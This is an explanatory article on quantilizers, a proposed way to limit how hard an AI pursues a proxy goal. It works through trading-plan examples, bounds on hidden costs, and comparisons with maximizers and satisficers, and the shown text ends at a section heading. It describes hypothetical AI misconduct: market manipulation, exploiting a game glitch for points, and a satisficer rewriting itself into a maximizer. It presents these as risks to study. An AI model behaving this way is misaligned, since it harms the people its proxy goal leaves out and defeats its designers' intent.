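# Quantilizers: AI agents that sample from the best fraction of trusted actions

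## Why limit how hard an AI pursues its goal

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent that pursues a goal without always taking the action it rates highest. Jessica Taylor introduced the design in 2015, when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. She was concerned that a capable machine might receive a slightly wrong instruction and cause harm by carrying it out very thoroughly.

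Theoretical work on such agents borrows its model of rational choice from economics and decision theory. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Since the agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it compares actions by their expected utility. This is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability given the action, added up over all outcomes: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where a is the action and o is an outcome. A bet that gives 100 units of utility half of the time and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 50, which is better than a certain 40. An expected utility maximizer (or "maximizer") calculates the expected utility of every available action and takes the action with the highest one. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), this is the standard assumption about instrumental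 rationality in the AI safety literature, and it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. The assumption concerns only how the agent chooses its means, so a maximizer may pursue money, paper clips or the relief of suffering.

Taylor's abstract, which opens MIRI's announcement *New paper*, illustrates the danger with a maximizer that trades on the stock market. Its operators tell it to make money, and its utility function counts only money. Suppose one trading plan earns $10 million in an orderly market, while another earns $10.1 million but has a good chance of causing a crash. The maximizer would choose the second plan even if it earned only one dollar more than the first, because a crash that leaves the agent's own balance intact doesn't lower the plan's score.

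The trading score in this example is a proxy utility, a written-down score that the agent ranks actions by and that may differ from what its designers want. The designers wanted money, but also many things nobody thought to write down, such as working markets. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why such omissions do more damage than one might expect: a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The agent will sacrifice everything the score leaves out for even a tiny gain in the score. For example, if the score rewards screwdrivers that are cheap and easy to produce, the highest-scoring screwdriver may be an extremely small one.

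Making an AI more capable does not fix this problem and can make it worse. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to play video games for points. If it finds a glitch that produces very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. A less capable program might never have found the glitch and would have kept playing the game.

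### Goodhart's law at the top of the range

Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The term now covers almost any case in which a measure becomes unreliable because people or machines aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that usually share the name.

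In the simplest of these, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. Picking the options with the highest scores tends to pick those whose errors raised their scores, so the results are worse than the scores predicted, though on average still better than a choice made without the proxy. This happens with any inexact measure, and by itself it only makes the results disappointing. The form that Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal is more serious. A measure can track a goal faithfully in every ordinary case but stop tracking it at the top of the measure's range, because the situations that produce extreme values may be very unlike those in which anyone checked the measure.

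That can happen in two ways. First, the measure may be an approximation that leaves out terms that are tiny within the observed range but large outside it, as when a statistician fits a straight line to the flat part of a curve. Second, the underlying relationship may change. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate up to its design limit may read too low in a hurricane, so predictions of storm damage based on its readings will be systematically wrong. In Taylor's trading case, more profitable plans presumably also serve the operators' wishes better within the range of normal trading. The plans that would break the market lie beyond that range, where profits are largest, and a maximizer is designed to seek the largest profit.

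In one mathematical model, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can lead to catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a world with finitely many states, each of which humans value between 0 and 1. The agent's valuation matches theirs except on some fraction of the states. If humans regard no state as perfect, one mismatch is enough to allow a catastrophic agent, meaning one that drives human value to its minimum as its optimizing power grows without limit. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. Humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An agent that agreed on the first three but valued the collision at 1 would crash the trains if it controlled the switches.

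This is a worst case. The theorem shows that such an agent can exist but doesn't give the probability that training would produce it. An agent whose one error made it dislike a good setting would be much less worrying. The tolerance also grows if humans count many states as perfect. But the number of settings rises exponentially with the number of switches, so a check strict enough to rule out every such error soon becomes impractical. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit optimization pressure, and they name quantilizers as one design that would do so.

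*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses the question of likelihood more directly. It studies agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, and sets out conditions under which virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To specify a safe objective, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. Random behaviour is harmless under the same conditions. For example, a humanoid robot that runs on an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit it. Because the danger comes from competence, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces something of value. This result depends on the premise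 that thorough pursuit of an arbitrary goal leaves people far worse off than incompetence does.

Restricting an AI's capability is an awkward way to limit how hard it pursues its goal. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources to pursue their goals harder, and that this kind of safety weakens as the systems improve. Designers would rather have a capable agent with the restraint built in.

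### Smaller goals, and goals with a ceiling

One way to restrain an AI is to limit the scope of its goal. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "domesticity" for making an AI safe by limiting its ambitions and activities. He reasoned that specifying how a machine should behave in the world at large is extremely hard, but that it may be feasible to specify how it should behave in one particular situation, and to motivate it to keep to a small scale and a narrow context. His standard example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, a commentary on the book, raises two difficulties. An oracle whose goal is to answer correctly might acquire vast resources to check its answers. The machine's notion of a small, contained effect also has to match ours, which is hard to engineer.

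In the discussion under *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's notes on that chapter of the book, one participant was surprised that Bostrom rated domesticity as the easier course. The participant recalled Bostrom's own warning that an AI with even a modest goal, such as making exactly ten paper clips, could end up covering the universe in computing machinery. A maximizer could go this far because of how it treats uncertainty.

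*Mild optimization*, an article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on the technical explanation website Arbital, describes an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The AI still has a reason to keep working after it paints the first car, because its expected utility is the probability that a pink car exists, and that probability never quite reaches 1. The paint might be the wrong shade, or the camera that inspected it might be faulty. The AI prefers a plan that gives 0.9999 certainty to one that gives 0.999, and there is always some further precaution to take. If every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses one more unit of energy, an AI that maximizes expected utility will prefer to use all the energy there is.

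The designers would instead like mild optimization, in which an agent pursues its goal to a good-enough degree without searching for extreme solutions. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from limiting an agent's impact. An agent told to minimize its side effects might try as hard as possible to push them to zero, and cause new problems by doing so.

### Why satisficing does not work

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent when an action is good enough. In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described how people stop looking once they find an option that meets some standard, which he called satisficing. Here, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility passes a fixed threshold. If the painting machine's threshold is 0.95, it will accept a plan with a 0.96 chance of producing a pink car.

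Satisficing improves on maximizing by removing the pressure towards extremes. But the threshold is only a minimum, so every extreme plan meets it too. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9 per cent probability of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paper clips as is physically possible, which would meet the requirement. Bostrom, who had suggested satisficing as an option, acknowledged the flaw. Whether a satisficer is safe depends on which acceptable plan it finds first, and the rule gives the designers no control over that.

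Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a satisficer able to improve itself can reach its threshold very easily by turning itself into a maximizer. The expected value of a utility U is at least as high when an agent that maximizes U exists as when an otherwise equal agent that satisfices U exists, because the maximizer always makes the best decision for U, whereas the satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. (Armstrong allows an exception for worlds in which other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.) So a satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could instead rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the strategy to its successor, which is easier if the rewriting is simple.

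Several readers immediately objected that a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change anything. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer also meets the target, while staying as it is might not. Another commenter supplied an example, which Armstrong added to the post. Sally, a satisficer, has a target of nine expected paper clips and enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paper clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, because nine is enough, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and get ten, so she would expect exactly nine. Rewriting herself is therefore the only way to meet her target. An agent that fixed its whole plan before the toss and stuck to it would not need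 to rewrite itself, but in this game it would have to plan on refusing the nine, so it would behave as a maximizer anyway.

Other readers preferred to cap the utility function, so that ten paper clips count for no more than nine. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It therefore has the same problem as the agent in the pink car example.

His title somewhat overstates the argument. Sally's game is contrived, and a satisficer comfortably above its threshold has no reason to become anything else. But it also has no reason not to, which is enough to make satisficing unreliable as a safeguard. Yudkowsky's version is more careful. He describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may approve just as readily of building a maximizer. The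 agent could also end up maximizing without fully rewriting itself, since at many points in its reasoning it would be as easy to take the highest-ranking option as another good one, and the threshold allows both.

### Taylor's proposal

Armstrong's post appeared on 21 October 2011. Taylor proposed her alternative nearly four years later, on 28 September 2015, in a forum post titled "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint". MIRI announced the full paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", on 29 November 2015. Taylor presented it in February 2016 at the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

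MIRI described the new rule as a way of making satisficing precise, but Taylor changed both the threshold and how the agent chooses. A satisficer may settle on any plan that meets a fixed threshold, however extreme the plan is. A quantilizer starts from the actions that a trusted source, such as a person doing the same job, might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

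## How a quantilizer chooses an action

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. Designers trust this distribution if they would be content to let the agent carry out an action drawn from it at random. An action may be a single trade or a complete trading plan. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Suppose the task is to cure cancer. A plan that reduced cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common might score well, but hardly any doctor would attempt it, so such a distribution would give it a very low probability.

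The designers also choose a number q, greater than 0 and at most 1, which sets how selective the agent is. The agent calculates the expected utility of every action and sorts the actions from best to worst. It adds up their base probabilities down the list until the total reaches q, then picks at random among the actions up to that point, in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, chooses at random from the top 10 per cent of the base distribution.

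The running total will often pass q partway through an action. In that case the agent keeps only as much of the action's probability as it needs to bring the total to exactly q. Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, and let G(a) be the combined base probability of all the actions that rank above it. The probability Q(a) that the quantilizer takes a is then:

- D(a) / q, if all of a fits within the top q, so that G(a) + D(a) ≤ q
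- 1 − G(a) / q, if the cut-off falls on a, so that G(a) < q < G(a) + D(a)
- 0, if the actions above a already fill the top q, so that G(a) ≥ q

Dividing by q makes the probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 1. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) gives an equivalent definition and calls q the agent's "leniency". He also proves that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The safety guarantee depends on this limit, which is called the probability-ratio cap. An action entirely within the top q becomes exactly 1/q times as likely, and the action at the cut-off becomes less than 1/q times as likely.

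### Five trading plans

Suppose a trading agent like the one in Taylor's example can choose from five plans. Plan A is the most ordinary and earns the least. Plan E is market manipulation, which has by far the highest expected utility but which human traders almost never attempt. The percentages are the chances that each kind of agent picks each plan.

| Plan | Expected utility | Imitation (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
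|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 39% | 78% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 10% | 20% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 9% | 90% | 0 |
| E (market manipulation) | 100 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| **Average over the agent's choices** | | 1.95 | 2.90 | 6.22 | 17.2 | 100 |

At q = 0.1 the agent starts with E, which has a base probability of 0.001, and adds D, which has 0.009. These total 0.01, so the agent needs another 0.09 to reach 0.1. It takes this from C, which has a base probability of 0.10. Dividing each share by 0.1 gives E a 1 per cent chance, D 9 per cent and C 90 per cent. The expected utility is 0.90 × 5 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 100 = 6.22, about three times what the agent would get by imitating the traders.

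The average rises as q falls, but a growing share of it comes from E, market manipulation. Manipulation accounts for 0.1 of the 1.95 under imitation, or about 5 per cent, rising to 16 per cent at q = 0.1 and 58 per cent at q = 0.01. The scores also leave out the damage that manipulation does. An operator who watched only the average would see an improvement each time they lowered q, without seeing where it came from. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, the chance of manipulation is one in ten at q = 0.01, and manipulation is certain at q = 0.001.

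The size of E's score doesn't affect how often the agent picks it, because the rule uses only the ranking. If E had an expected utility of a million instead of 100, a 0.1-quantilizer would still pick it 1 per cent of the time.

Sometimes the cut-off falls among several actions with the same expected utility. Carey, following Taylor, allows the agent to put such actions in any order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which analyses quantilizers alongside other decision rules, instead divides the available probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose C were two plans with a utility of 5 each, one with a base probability of 0.06 and the other with 0.04. At q = 0.1, the agent would pick them 54 and 36 per cent of the time under the proportional rule, or 60 and 30 per cent of the time if it put the likelier plan first.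 Both methods respect the cap and give an expected utility of 6.22, so the choice between them matters only if one of the tied plans does harm that the score does not measure.

### A share of probability, chosen at random

The fraction q is a share of the base distribution's probability, so "the top 10 per cent" is not necessarily a tenth of the available actions. If the agent counted actions instead, the top fifth of the five trading plans would be E alone, and the agent would be a maximizer. Counting would also make the result depend on how finely the agent divided up its options. If it listed a thousand slight variations of E, they would fill the whole top tenth of its list. When the agent goes by probability, the thousand variations share E's original probability of 0.001, and a 0.1-quantilizer's chance of manipulating the market stays at 1 per cent.

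Keeping every action that scores within 10 per cent of the best would also fail, because no other plan in the table comes near E's score and E would again be the only one left. Both rules ignore what human traders usually do, which is the information that makes E look suspicious. A quantilizer relies on this information, so it is only as good as its base distribution. If traders manipulated the market a tenth of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer would always manipulate it.

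The random choice matters as much as the ranking. *Embedded Agency* compares it to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if the person picking has no reason to trust any particular apple. Ranking the apples first weakens this protection by a limited amount. Suppose the heap holds 1,000 apples and the person picks at random from the 100 that look best. If the rotten apple is among those 100, the chance of picking it rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

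A rule that always took the action at, say, the 95th percentile would lose this protection. With millions of possible actions, the one at that percentile probably has a tiny base probability, and the rule would raise it to 100 per cent. If that action were harmful, the agent would do harm every time it faced that decision.

Designers could also keep the random choice but exclude the top of the ranking, for example by drawing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles. This would help if they knew that the dangerous actions had the highest scores, and if a good action short of the best were enough for the task. In the trading example, it would rule out both D and E. But a harmful plan could just as well rank at the 90th percentile, where its probability would still rise tenfold. Without some knowledge of where harmful actions rank, designers would give up expected utility and get no tighter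 cap in return.

### From imitation to maximizing

At q = 1 the agent samples from the whole base distribution, so it imitates that distribution and ignores its utility function. As q approaches 0 it acts more like a maximizer, but Carey notes that it picks the best action only from the support of the base distribution, meaning the actions with a probability above zero. Suppose a sixth trading plan, F, had an expected utility of 1,000 and a base probability of zero. A maximizer would choose F, but a quantilizer never would. With a finite list of actions, the agent starts to act as a maximizer within the support before q reaches zero. In the table this happens at q = 0.001, the base probability of E.

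Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures how selective a process is in bits, as the base-two logarithm of one divided by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A quantilizer samples from the top q of its base distribution, so it applies log2(1/q) bits of selection. This is 1 bit at q = 0.5, about 3.3 bits at 0.1, 6.6 at 0.01 and 10 at 0.001. Each halving of q adds one bit. A single draw may do better by luck, as when a 0.1-quantilizer picks plan E, which is in the top thousandth, but the formula measures only how hard the agent selects.

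The number of bits is a poor guide to the quality of the result unless one knows the base distribution. In Yudkowsky's example, nobody could expect to get a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling a book's letters at random, even in a trillion tries. A trillion tries corresponds to about 40 bits, so 40 bits of selection from random letters would still produce gibberish. Three bits from the work of professional playwrights would give a play from the best eighth of their output.

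A large number of bits can still make an agent very powerful. Suppose a maximizer has a long, fixed list of random draws from the base distribution and can only output the position of one entry. If q is 1 in 2ⁿ, about one entry in every 2ⁿ belongs to the top q. The first such entry probably comes early enough that the maximizer can write its position in about n bits. So a maximizer limited to a message slightly longer than n bits can do at least as well as a typical draw from the quantilizer.

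The comparison also works in the other direction if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions. Any plan that takes n bits to describe then has a probability of at least about 1 in 2ⁿ. A quantilizer with q at or below that probability will pick a plan at least as good as the best n-bit plan. With a very small q, it therefore has about as much power as a maximizer that can send a correspondingly long message. A distribution based on human behaviour may not give these plans as much probability, since a plan can be short to describe and still be something nobody would do.

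### Approximating the rule with samples

Nobody can list every plan a human trader might follow with its exact probability, but drawing examples from the distribution is much easier, either by recording people or by training a model to imitate them. To approximate a 0.1-quantilizer, the agent can draw 1,000 plans, score them all and choose at random among the best 100. In the trading example, this closely matches the exact rule. The 100 plans would contain, on average, one copy of E and nine of D, and almost all the rest would be C.

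At q = 0.01, the agent would have to draw 10,000 plans to have 100 left. In general, it must draw k/q plans to keep k of them. Best-of-N sampling is a shortcut in which the agent draws only 1/q plans and takes the best one. At q = 0.1, however, the ten draws from the table contain nothing better than B about 31 per cent of the time.

If the agent already knows roughly where the cut-off is, perhaps from an earlier batch, it can draw plans one at a time until it accepts one. For q = 0.1 in the trading example, it would accept every D and E, accept C nine times out of ten, and reject A and B. The chance of accepting a draw is then 0.001 + 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.1, so the agent needs ten draws on average, and its choices follow the exact rule. The average number of draws is always 1/q, because only a fraction q of the base distribution is acceptable.

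The number of draws needed therefore doubles with every extra bit of selection. Ten bits take about a thousand draws, 20 bits about a million and 30 bits about a billion. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from models that imitate human output, argues that this is a serious practical weakness and that developers would probably gain more capability by training a bigger model for longer.

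Developers can instead do the selection before training, so that the finished agent needs only one draw per decision. Carey ranks a set of human demonstrations by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and trains an imitator on those alone. But the amount of data needed still grows as 1/q. The largest of Carey's three datasets holds 3,835 demonstrations, and the top 1 per cent of that is only 38. Carey also points out that the theoretical guarantee applies to the exact distribution, which the trained agent only approximates.

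A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests another method for training data that already includes scores. Developers could train a model on the outputs and their scores, then prompt it for an output whose score would fall in the top 5 per cent of those in the data. This also avoids repeated draws, but it depends on the model having learned what such outputs look like.

For very small values of q, the agent would have to search for good actions instead of sampling at random until it found one. In principle, developers could keep this search close to the base distribution by training a second system to bet on whether an action came from the agent or from the base distribution. With the odds set according to q, the second system would profit whenever it found a kind of action that the agent took more than 1/q times as often as it occurs in the base distribution. The agent would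 learn to avoid such actions, but this would enforce the 1/q cap only for patterns that the second system could learn to recognize.

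## The limit on hidden costs, and when it holds

The probability-ratio cap also limits harm that the agent's score leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action a, such as a trading plan's damage to the market. The designers don't have to know what this cost is or how to measure it. They assume only that it is never negative, so an action may be worse than its score suggests but not better. A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most 1/q times that of an action drawn from the base distribution.

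The proof starts from the cap, which is Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q for every action a. Since c(a) is not negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality, so Q(a) × c(a) ≤ D(a) × c(a) / q. Adding this up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. MIRI explains that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The expected cost can also be the probability of a bad outcome. If plans drawn from human traders have a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market, a 0.1-quantilizer using those plans as its base distribution has at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

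The limit applies to the average over the agent's random choices, so an unlucky draw can still be the worst action available. It is also relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution comes from human traders who often crash the market.

The actual cost may be much lower than the limit. It reaches the limit only if all the hidden cost comes from actions whose probability rises by the full factor of 1/q. If harm is unrelated to an action's score, selecting by score leaves the average harm unchanged. If only plan A in the trading example did hidden damage, a 0.5-quantilizer would do none, because it never picks A. But the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), expects the limit to become a closer estimate of the actual cost as q falls, because stronger selection favours actions whose scores are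 too high.

### Why no other rule does better

Suppose the designers require the agent's expected hidden cost to be at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the cost function turns out to be. Any rule that meets this requirement must respect the probability-ratio cap. A rule that breaks the cap takes some action x with probability greater than D(x) / q. If the hidden cost is 1 for x and 0 for everything else, the rule's expected cost is its probability of taking x, and the base distribution's is D(x). The rule's expected cost is therefore above the limit of D(x) / q. If D(x) is zero, the limit is also zero, so any chance of taking x breaks it.

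The designers now want the highest expected utility that the cap allows. At q = 0.1 in the trading example, the cap lets the agent take E at most 1 per cent of the time and D at most 9 per cent. The other three plans have base probabilities of at least 10 per cent, so the cap doesn't restrict them. The agent does best by taking E and D as often as the cap allows and C the remaining 90 per cent of the time, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does.

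The same reasoning works for any list of actions. If an action is below its cap while a lower-scoring action has some probability, moving probability from the lower-scoring action to the better one raises expected utility without breaking the cap. Once the best actions are at their caps, no such move is left, and the resulting distribution is a quantilizer.

Carey credits both the cost limit and this optimality theorem to Taylor. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a short forum introduction, considers the theorem the important part of the work, because many other methods also keep an agent close to a safe policy. The theorem applies when designers have a policy they know is safe but know nothing about the hidden cost except that it isn't negative. Designers who know more can do better. For example, if they knew that market manipulation was the only harmful plan, they could ban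 it and always take D.

In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor considers an agent that maximizes its expected score minus a penalty proportional to the logarithm of its largest probability ratio. For any given largest ratio, the agent scores highest by giving the best actions as much probability as that ratio allows. It is therefore a quantilizer, and the size of the penalty determines q.

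### An adversary who places the errors

In a post that LessWrong's *Quantilization* index dates to 9 January 2016, Taylor gave a second interpretation of the rule. Suppose the designers know that the score is accurate on average for ordinary actions, meaning that if they draw actions from the base distribution, the average gap between score and true value is at most k. They don't know which actions have the large gaps. The agent chooses its probabilities, then an imaginary adversary sets the true values to make the agent do as badly as possible while keeping the average gap within k.

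Making an action better than its score would use up some of the permitted error and could only help the agent, so the adversary makes every error a hidden cost, with an average of k under the base distribution. If it puts the whole error on one action a, which has probability D(a) under the base distribution, that action's hidden cost is k / D(a). An agent that takes this action with probability P(a) then loses k × P(a) / D(a) on average. The adversary therefore does the most damage by putting the whole error on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor.

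A quantilizer's largest ratio is at most 1/q, so its value is guaranteed to be at least:

expected utility − k / q

A maximizer that always chooses E raises the probability of E by a factor of 1,000 and may lose 1,000k. If no human trader ever manipulated the market, the maximizer's possible loss would be unlimited, because E could cause any loss without affecting the average over ordinary plans.

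The optimality theorem implies that the agent's best reply to the adversary is to quantilize for some value of q. Taylor also allows the agent to do nothing, which has a value of zero, so the agent acts only if it can guarantee a value above zero.

### Choosing q

Suppose manipulation does 100 units of hidden damage in the trading example. Human traders choose it once in a thousand times, so the expected hidden damage, k, is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. All of this damage comes from E, whose probability rises by the full factor of 1/q at every setting in the table below, so the true values equal the guaranteed limits.

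| Hidden cost of E | Imitation (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 | 2.90 | 6.22 | 17.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 2.70 | 5.22 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −3.78 | −82.8 | −900 |

With a hidden cost of 100, the 0.01-quantilizer does best and the maximizer gains nothing. With a hidden cost of 1,000, the designers should have the agent imitate human traders, since even q = 0.5 does slightly worse. At 2,000, even imitation has a value of −0.05, so the agent should decline to act if it can.

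Designers who know k can find the best q by starting from imitation and removing the lowest-ranked plans one at a time. Each removal raises the guaranteed value if the plan's score is below it. When E costs 100, imitation guarantees 1.85, which is more than A's score of 1, so the designers should remove A. This lowers q to 0.5 and raises the guarantee to 2.70, which is more than B's score of 2. Removing B brings q to 0.11 and the guarantee to 5.2, just above C's score of 5. Removing C brings q to 0.01 and the guarantee to 7.2. Plan D scores 8, so the designers should keep it. When E costs 1,000, imitation guarantees 0.95, which is less than A's score, so they should keep every plan.

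The best value of q thus depends on both the hidden cost and how much better the top actions score. If every action had the same score, selecting among them would add risk and no benefit. If k were zero, the agent could maximize within the support of the base distribution without any hidden cost. Halving q doubles the penalty k / q, so it is worthwhile only if expected utility rises by at least as much as the penalty does. In the trading example with a hidden cost of 100, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.005 raises expected utility from 17.2 to 26.4 but raises the penalty from 10 to 20.

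Finding k is harder than using it. Gillen objects to setting q by deciding how much hidden cost to accept, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost would be too much. He prefers to measure how far the score is from the truth on ordinary actions. In machine learning, a generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's average error on new data from the same distribution as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to test the model on examples held back from training and add a margin for sampling error.

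These bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16 per cent on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, when its true error is around 1.8 per cent. In his own simulations he assumed a bound more than 10 times the actual error. An estimate of k that is 10 times too high makes the agent too cautious. If the hidden cost of manipulation is 100 but the designers allow for 1,000, they will choose imitation and get 1.85 instead of 7.2.

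Underestimating k does much more damage. Designers who think manipulation costs 100 will set q to 0.01, and if it actually costs 1,000, they will lose an average of 82.8 per decision. This mistake is easy to make when harmful actions are rare. About 37 per cent of samples of 1,000 human trading plans would contain no manipulation, so the score would appear to have no hidden cost. Testing can't give a reliable upper limit unless the designers also know how bad a single action could be. Gillen's model meets this condition by assuming that every true value lies between 0 and 1. It also depends on people being able to judge the true value of the sampled actions, and he lists the limits of human judgement among his approach's main unsolved problems.

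### When the score can also be too low

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are always harmful, but some may be beneficial. A trader who avoids manipulation may help maintain trust in the market, a benefit that a score based on profits would miss. Carey therefore defines a hidden reward, the true value of an action minus its score, which can be positive or negative. He assumes that its average over the base distribution is at least −k. He reasons that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it properly.

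The best strategy depends on how large the hidden rewards can be in each direction:

| Possible errors in the score | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Actions can be worse than their scores by any amount, but better only by a limited amount | Quantilizing |
| Actions can be better than their scores by any amount, but worse only by a limited amount | Imitation or maximizing, depending on the sizes of k and the largest loss |
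| Actions can be better or worse than their scores by any amount | Imitation |

Taylor's original assumption, that no action is better than its score, belongs in the top row. Carey extends the proof to allow hidden benefits of up to b, which lowers the guarantee by a further b × (1 − q) / q. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, allowing each trading plan to be even one unit better than its score lowers the guarantee from 5.22 to −3.78. In the worst case, manipulation has a hidden cost of 1,099 and every other plan has a hidden benefit of 1, so the average effect under the base distribution is still −0.1. Imitation, which is quantilizing with q = 1, would still guarantee 1.85.

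Carey also notes that many ways of combining imitation with optimization provide no such protection. For example, an agent might maximize a weighted sum of its score and a bonus for acting like a human. If it has a continuous range of actions, each exact action has a base probability of zero. An agent that always picks the action with the highest sum then risks an unlimited loss, however large the bonus for human-like behaviour.

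When hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, a quantilizer can do badly because the benefits may fall on actions it never picks. Suppose no trading plan can be more than 50 units worse than its score. An adversary can make C, D and E each 50 units worse and give A a hidden benefit of 10.8, which keeps the average at −0.1. A 0.1-quantilizer never picks A, so it gets 6.22 − 50 = −43.78. A maximizer is guaranteed at least 100 − 50 = 50, and an imitator is guaranteed at least 1.85. If losses could reach 100, the maximizer's guarantee would fall to zero and imitation would be the better choice.

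Carey proves that under these conditions the worst case for any strategy is no better than a weighted average of the guarantees for imitation and maximizing. This average cannot exceed the larger of the two guarantees, which is enough for his conclusion. He writes that it cannot exceed either guarantee, but it can exceed the smaller one.

Quantilizing can still be useful when losses have a limit. The problem here comes from the hidden benefits. If losses could reach 100 but hidden benefits were impossible, the 0.01-quantilizer would guarantee 7.2, compared with 1.85 for imitation and zero for the maximizer, as in the table of hidden costs.

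If the hidden rewards are unlimited in both directions, any departure from the base distribution could be disastrous, so only an exact imitator is safe. An adversary can assign an enormous cost to an action that the agent takes more often than humans do, and balance it with an enormous benefit on an action that the agent takes less often. The average over human behaviour then stays the same while the agent's losses grow without limit.

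Carey's result is consistent with Taylor's second reading, in which the score can also be wrong in either direction, because the two assume that designers know different things. Carey limits the average error, so large benefits can cancel large costs. Taylor limits the average size of the errors, which counts a benefit of 1,000 and a cost of 1,000 as two errors of 1,000. The quantilizer keeps its guarantee under this stricter condition because the hidden costs alone can average no more than k. Designers who expect errors in both directions therefore need to estimate the size of the errors, not just know that human behaviour turns out well on average.

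This can make k very large. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when everyday actions tend to have a very high or very low expected utility. This could happen if small decisions set off long chains of consequences that a superintelligent agent could predict but a human could not. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. An imitator breaks even on average. If the top tenth by score all happen to be harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 1,000 on every decision. That loss is within the cost limit, but the limit is too high to be useful. The harm alone averages 500 under the base distribution, and the quantilizer may incur up to 10 times as much, or 5,000.

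Quantilizing therefore suits narrow tasks, where an action is unlikely to be far better than its score, more than it suits an agent that acts freely in the world. Carey concludes that it provides useful guarantees only when hidden benefits have a limit, though it may help more widely in practice. Only one of the three environments where he tested it meets that condition.

### Why the top of the ranking stays in

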